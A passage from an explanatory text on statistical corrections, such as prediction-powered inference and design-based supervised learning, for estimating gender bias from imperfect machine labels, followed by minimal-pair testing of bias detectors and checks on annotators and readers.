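The uncorrected result is precise but wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes the error, but the corrected result is less precise than an estimate made without the detector. The correction therefore makes more sense when the error rates come from a larger, separate audit of similar texts.

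Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, starts with the machine's average and subtracts its average error on the labelled texts:

estimate = average machine label, all texts − average of (machine label − human label), labelled texts

The detector flags 28% of the letters about women. In a sample of 200 of the letters about women, it flags 56, while human labellers find 40 stereotyped. The detector's rate is therefore 8 percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting this excess from 28% gives a corrected estimate of 20%. For letters about men, the detector flags 20% and the excess is zero, so the estimate stays at 20%.

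The width of the interval depends mainly on how much the errors vary. The detector in this example is mediocre, and its 20,000 labels narrow the interval about as much as having people label 66 more letters of each kind. If it mislabeled only 2% of letters, equally in both directions, the interval would shrink to about 3 points either way.

The method assumes that the labelled texts come from the same population as the unlabelled texts and that the detector was not trained on them. A developer with only one set of labelled texts can use the variant in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which trains the detector on some of them and measures its errors on the others, in rotation. *PPI++* (2023) adds a setting that gives the machine labels less weight when they are poor.

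Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, suits studies that relate bias to several factors at once, such as the candidate's gender and the referee's rank. The researcher first chooses texts for expert labelling with known probabilities. A model then learns to predict the expert label from the machine label and other information, always making predictions for texts it did not train on. Each text gets a corrected value:

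corrected value = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / probability of selection

For a text without an expert label, the corrected value is the model's prediction. Suppose the experts label 2% of the letters, and the model predicts 0.4 for one that they label harmless (0). Its corrected value is 0.4 + (0 − 0.4) / 0.02, or −19.6. That number makes no sense for a single letter, but each labelled letter represents 50, and the errors cancel out over the whole collection. The researcher then uses the corrected values in an ordinary regression.

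Bias in the detector, however large, doesn't invalidate the result. But the method requires that every text had a known, non-zero chance of selection, that the whole collection was available from the start, and that the expert labels are right. The method can't correct the label of an individual letter.

Egami and colleagues show why a good accuracy score is not enough. In a simulation with machine labels that were 90% accurate, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real dataset of toxic comments, a language model was right 57% of the time, and its estimates of each class's share were off by 35 points on average. Correcting the estimates with 100 expert labels removed essentially all of this bias. But the typical error was then 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone, so adding the machine labels barely reduced the error.

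*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets. One consisted of 10,000 online biographies labelled with the person's gender, which is close to the subject of gender bias but is not a label for bias. On average, both methods came closer to the right regression results than expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning came closest. On a set of newspaper articles, however, it did worse than expert labels alone, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

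A larger test, reported in *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. It covered 37 labelling tasks from published social science and 2,361 comparisons between groups of texts, some of them texts by male and female authors. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, analyses using uncorrected machine labels still found one in 30–38% of cases. Corrections brought this rate close to the intended 5%, but missed real differences much more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between the two kinds of error on average. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and better ones should make machine labels more useful. For a modest collection, though, a researcher should check whether the audit sample alone would answer the question.

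### Minimal pairs

An audit measures how often a detector errs but not why. Minimal pairs help explain the errors. A researcher changes one thing in a text from the collection and compares the detector's outputs for the two versions, much as Samory and colleagues did with their edited tweets.

| Change | Invented example | What it reveals in a lexicon | What it reveals in a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
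| Swap the gender | "He is warm and helps everyone" / "She is warm and helps everyone" | A different score means that gendered words are on the list | A different score means that it treats gender as evidence |
| Negate | "Women are worse at maths" / "Women are not worse at maths" | An unchanged score means that it has no working rule for "not" | An unchanged label suggests that it reacts to the topic, not the claim |
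| Quote | "Women can't manage people" / "He was wrong to say that women can't manage people" | An unchanged score is almost certain, since the same words match | An unchanged label means that it may flag people who object to sexism |
| Change the target | "She is abrasive" / "This cleaning powder is abrasive" | An unchanged score means that it ignores whom a word describes | An unchanged label suggests that it has learned a keyword |

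Unlike with a fine-tuned model, a reader can predict most of a lexicon's results from its word list and matching rules, so for a lexicon the tests mainly catch programming errors.

The edited texts also need human labels, because the correct label is not always obvious. "She is not too emotional to lead" contains a negation, but many readers would still object to it in a reference letter. The correct label also depends on the codebook, since EXIST's yes-or-no label covers reports of sexism and EDOS's does not.

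A detector should count as passing a pair only if it labels both versions correctly, except when the pair is a gender swap. If each pair has one biased and one harmless text, a detector that flags everything labels half the texts correctly but passes none of the pairs. For gender swaps, it is worth comparing the scores as well as the labels, because a rise from 0.30 to 0.48 stays below the usual cut-off but still shows that gender affects the score.

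*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) tests six language models by swapping the gender in image captions and checking whether the models assign each emotion equally often to men and women. None of the six showed a significant difference for "suffering". Equal rates are a reasonable standard here because the captions differ only in gender.

The auditor can also use swaps to find the cause of the false gap in the letters. The auditor takes harmless letters about men, of which the detector flags 5%, and changes the names and pronouns to make them about women. If the detector now flags 15%, the names and pronouns are responsible, and masking them or rebalancing the training data might help. If it still flags 5%, the original letters about women must contain something else that triggers the flags, such as more references to family. A few dozen pairs can reveal this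 kind of fault, but they can't replace the audit because they don't show how often such sentences occur in the collection.

### Agreement with annotators and effects on readers

The checks so far rely on human labels being correct. Smirnov and colleagues also examined a dataset in which people described an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, and annotators then guessed the emotion. The annotators' majority guess was wrong for 23.4% of the men's descriptions and 18.2% of the women's. A classifier that reproduced these guesses perfectly would pass an audit based on them but still misidentify men's emotions more often than women's. These errors can be measured only because the writers had recorded what they felt.

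Bias has no such record to check against. Annotators can judge whether a letter fits the codebook's definition of a stereotype, but their judgments don't show whether the wording changes what a hiring committee thinks of the candidate. Testing that requires an experiment on readers, like those Gaucher and colleagues ran with job advertisements. Researchers could take letters that the detector flagged, rewrite only the flagged phrases, and randomly assign each reader one version to rate. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 readers per version. The researchers should use many letters, since a result from one might depend on its particular wording. They should also reword unflagged phrases in a comparison set, because any rewriting can make a letter sound better or worse.
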